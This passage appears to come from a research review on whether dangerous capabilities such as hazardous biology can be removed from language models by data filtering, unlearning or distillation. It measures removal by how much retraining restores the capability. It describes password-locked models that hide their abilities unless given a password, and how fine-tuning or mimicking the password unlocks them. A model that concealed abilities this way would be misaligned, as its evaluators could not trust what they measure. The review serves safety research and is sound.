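One test is to measure how much training a model needs to regain a capability to a stated level. This amount means little by itself, because a model that never learned a subject also improves when trained on it. Researchers therefore usually compare it with the amount needed by a model of the same size whose developers filtered the subject out of its training data.

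Suppose the reference model needs 1,000 training steps to score 60% on a virology test (these figures are invented). Model A needs 900 steps, so its past training gave it almost no head start, and the capability is probably absent. Model B needs only 20 steps, which is too few to teach the subject, so most of the knowledge must have been in the weights already, and the capability was switched off. A model that needs 400 steps is harder to classify, because it may have kept some knowledge of virology, or it may know related things that make virology easier to learn.

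By this test, deleting the biology weights in the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues removed the model's knowledge of biology, since relearning it took as much training as it did for the strictly filtered model. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) left much of that knowledge in place, since relearning it took only about a seventh as much training.

The comparison can't distinguish a removed capability from one the model never learned. Only training records can, though the difference hardly matters to someone worried about misuse. The reference model may also have some of the capability. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 learned some basic French from fragments in English documents.

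If a capability returns after little retraining, that is good evidence that it was only switched off. Needing a lot of retraining is weaker evidence that the capability is absent. For example, retraining the permutation-keyed model on some of its locked biographies gave it no head start on the others, even though the right key would have unlocked them immediately.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues built models whose hidden abilities were known in advance. They fine-tuned language models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The tasks were writing programs, solving math problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions.

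The locks were weak enough that fine-tuning on a single good example, without the password, often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked performance on other kinds, including some locked with a different password. Interpreting these results doesn't require a reference model, because a model can't learn to program from one worked example.

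Recovery was less complete when the examples were often wrong or hard for the model to imitate. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that this matters most when the model's abilities exceed those of the people testing it, because they couldn't write good examples.

El Feghali and colleagues argue that later password schemes, including SudoLM (2025), have the same weakness because the password is ordinary input, and someone can train the model to behave as if the password were present. But their comparison of password schemes with their own key is uneven, because Greenblatt and colleagues hid general skills while the key protected unrelated facts.

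### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether knowledge a model never learned stays absent. They removed documents about hazardous biology from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training set. A looser filter used a classifier to recheck some of those documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

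The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the version without answer options, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The team then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology text. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models protected only after training.

In a second test, the models were further trained on ordinary Wikipedia text. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after the original training that scrambles a model's activations on harmful subjects, but had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores. Unrelated text can hardly have taught the models hazardous biology, so circuit breaking must have left the knowledge in place.

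Rathi and Radford filtered medical text, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, out of the training data for models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Removing single tokens did less damage to biology than removing whole documents, for the same loss of medicine. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Models treated with RMU started with a much higher error on medical text than any of the filtered models, but they needed the least retraining to recover, with 13 times fewer tokens than the best filter. A model's performance before retraining is therefore a poor guide to what it still contains.

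The absolute amount of text needed to relearn a capability varies enormously between studies. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also filtered out medicine, and their filtered model with about 1 billion parameters needed only 0.1 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model's error on such papers. They measured how well a model predicts the words of medical papers, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested for specific facts. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so a little practice with the style of research papers probably made up for much of the filtered model's missing knowledge. The amount of retraining text is therefore meaningful only when reported with the kind of text used and the score to be reached.

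Filtering also seems to work better for some capabilities than for others. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact.

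### Does unlearning last?

Unlearning methods try to remove a capability from a trained model. Most adjust the existing weights until the unwanted outputs disappear, but the Korean experiment showed that this can leave the capability easy to recover.

Lee and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs, makes the removal of a capability last longer. They applied three unlearning methods to a model and then used it as the teacher for a student with random starting weights. The students relearned Korean, or multiplication and division, much more slowly than their teachers did, in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so if those no longer show any Korean, the student doesn't learn it, even if the teacher's weights still encode it.

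The method is expensive because it trains a new model. To reduce the cost, the team damaged the old weights instead of discarding them:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + αβ × random number.

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, an old weight of 2 and a random number of 0.5 give a new weight of 0.4 × 2 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.83. Distillation then repairs the wanted abilities. Larger values of α made relearning slower, but the repair took more computation. At its strongest setting, the method matched perfect filtering with 60–80% of the computation, and only 0.01% of the training data needed labels.

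Results were less clear on a realistic model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The method slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled on too little text, only 0.015% as much as the original training set.

Two later studies also use distillation. In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025), retraining a model on 20% of the visual facts it had forgotten raised its accuracy on them only from 29.3% to 30.6%. Retraining on more of the data raised it further. *DUET* (2026) distills from a teacher whose prompt tells it to withhold a subject. Telling the teacher to ignore its instructions brought the subject back, but the distilled model still withheld it. This test didn't involve retraining, so it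 can't show whether the knowledge was gone.

Glarou and Jaggi tried to make a model that would learn the removed subject more slowly than a model that had never learned it. They trained on filtered text, but after every 50 steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model then needed to match an unfiltered model's error.

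| Parameters | Documents filtered | Tokens filtered | Documents filtered, then RMU | Documents filtered, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, restoring the capability took about 20 times as many tokens after suppression as after document filtering, and suppression did little damage to general ability. The trend with size is less certain than it looks, because the team pretrained only one model for each entry and weakened the suppression at the largest size. Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of what that model had trained on.

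Suppression makes learning harder. It slowed relearning even in a 113-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered text, so a model that relearns slowly may still have the knowledge. If a model needs 20 times as much training as the reference to relearn medicine, that ratio therefore doesn't measure how little it knows about the subject.

The starting error was misleading here too. Two versions of the smallest model differed only in whether suppression and ordinary training shared the running averages that guide weight updates. The error on medical papers rose by 10.99 with shared averages and by 0.47 with separate ones. Yet the two models needed almost the same amount of retraining, 1.62 and 1.66 times as much as a filtered model. Nearly all the extra error disappeared within the first few steps of retraining.

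### Who holds the weights and the selectors?

Whether a switched-off capability is safe depends on what the user has. The table follows from the definitions of the three states.

| | Never learned | Removed | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider runs the model and keeps the selectors | Protects | Protects | Protects while the provider's controls hold |
| The user has the weights but no module or key | Protects up to the cost of learning | Protects up to the cost of relearning | Protects only if the key is hard to find and relearning is costly |
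| The user has the weights and every selector | Protects up to the cost of learning | Protects up to the cost of relearning | Doesn't protect |

A provider that runs the model itself can rely on a switch, because users can't change the weights or choose the selector. The switch fails if someone steals the weights or if a prompt can operate it. A provider that lets customers fine-tune the model also needs to be careful, because fine-tuning can restore a capability that is only switched off.

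Filtering can still help such a provider, because safeguards that screen questions and answers sometimes fail. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. They expect that a developer could add the missing subject later without training from scratch, but that an outsider would still find this expensive. O'Brien and colleagues suggest serving everybody the same filtered model but letting only trusted users connect it to a database of sensitive documents, so that access to the database acts as the selector.

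If a developer releases the weights without the module that holds a capability, users' copies lack that capability, to the extent that training confined it to that module. If the developer withholds only a key, the capability is still in the weights but switched off.

For someone who has the weights, data may be a bigger obstacle to relearning a capability than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps isn't much, because anyone able to run 100 could almost certainly run more. But they estimate that collecting suitable text could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. The dataset they used, which contains only fairly harmless material, came from a project that cost over $200,000.

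A user with all the weights, modules and keys can turn the capability on, which is the intended result if the user is authorised. A capability is unavailable to anyone with all these parts only if it is missing from every one of them, and then only until someone retrains the model to restore it.

### Could a model work out or look up what it lacks?

Filtering and removal work only if a model can't easily replace the missing knowledge. A capable model might infer it from related subjects, or read it in documents that a user or search tool supplies. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering could become less effective in very large models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses or from a handful in the prompt.

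A test with documents supports the objection. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a research abstract containing the answer with each question. The filtered models did well, which shows that they could still use facts they lacked when an abstract supplied them.

One reply is that the model adds little, because a person with the same search tool could find the documents without it. This is convincing for the questions in the test, which the team designed to be easy for anyone with the abstract. It is less convincing for a task that requires combining many technical papers, where a model might help much more.

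Another option is to add a second safeguard. Circuit breaking complements filtering because it made the models worse at using hazardous passages in the prompt. But no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together, and someone with the weights could use both.

Rathi and Radford point out that a model without the knowledge would have to reason at length about a dangerous task, which gives a monitoring system more text to examine. This helps only when the provider runs the model, as is also true of the reply to the same objection about GRAM.

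In Rathi and Radford's tests, filtering became more effective as models grew, contrary to the objection that larger models can more easily infer a missing subject from related ones. But their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and the largest in O'Brien and colleagues' tests had 6.9 billion. Models that small may be too weak to reconstruct a missing subject by reasoning.
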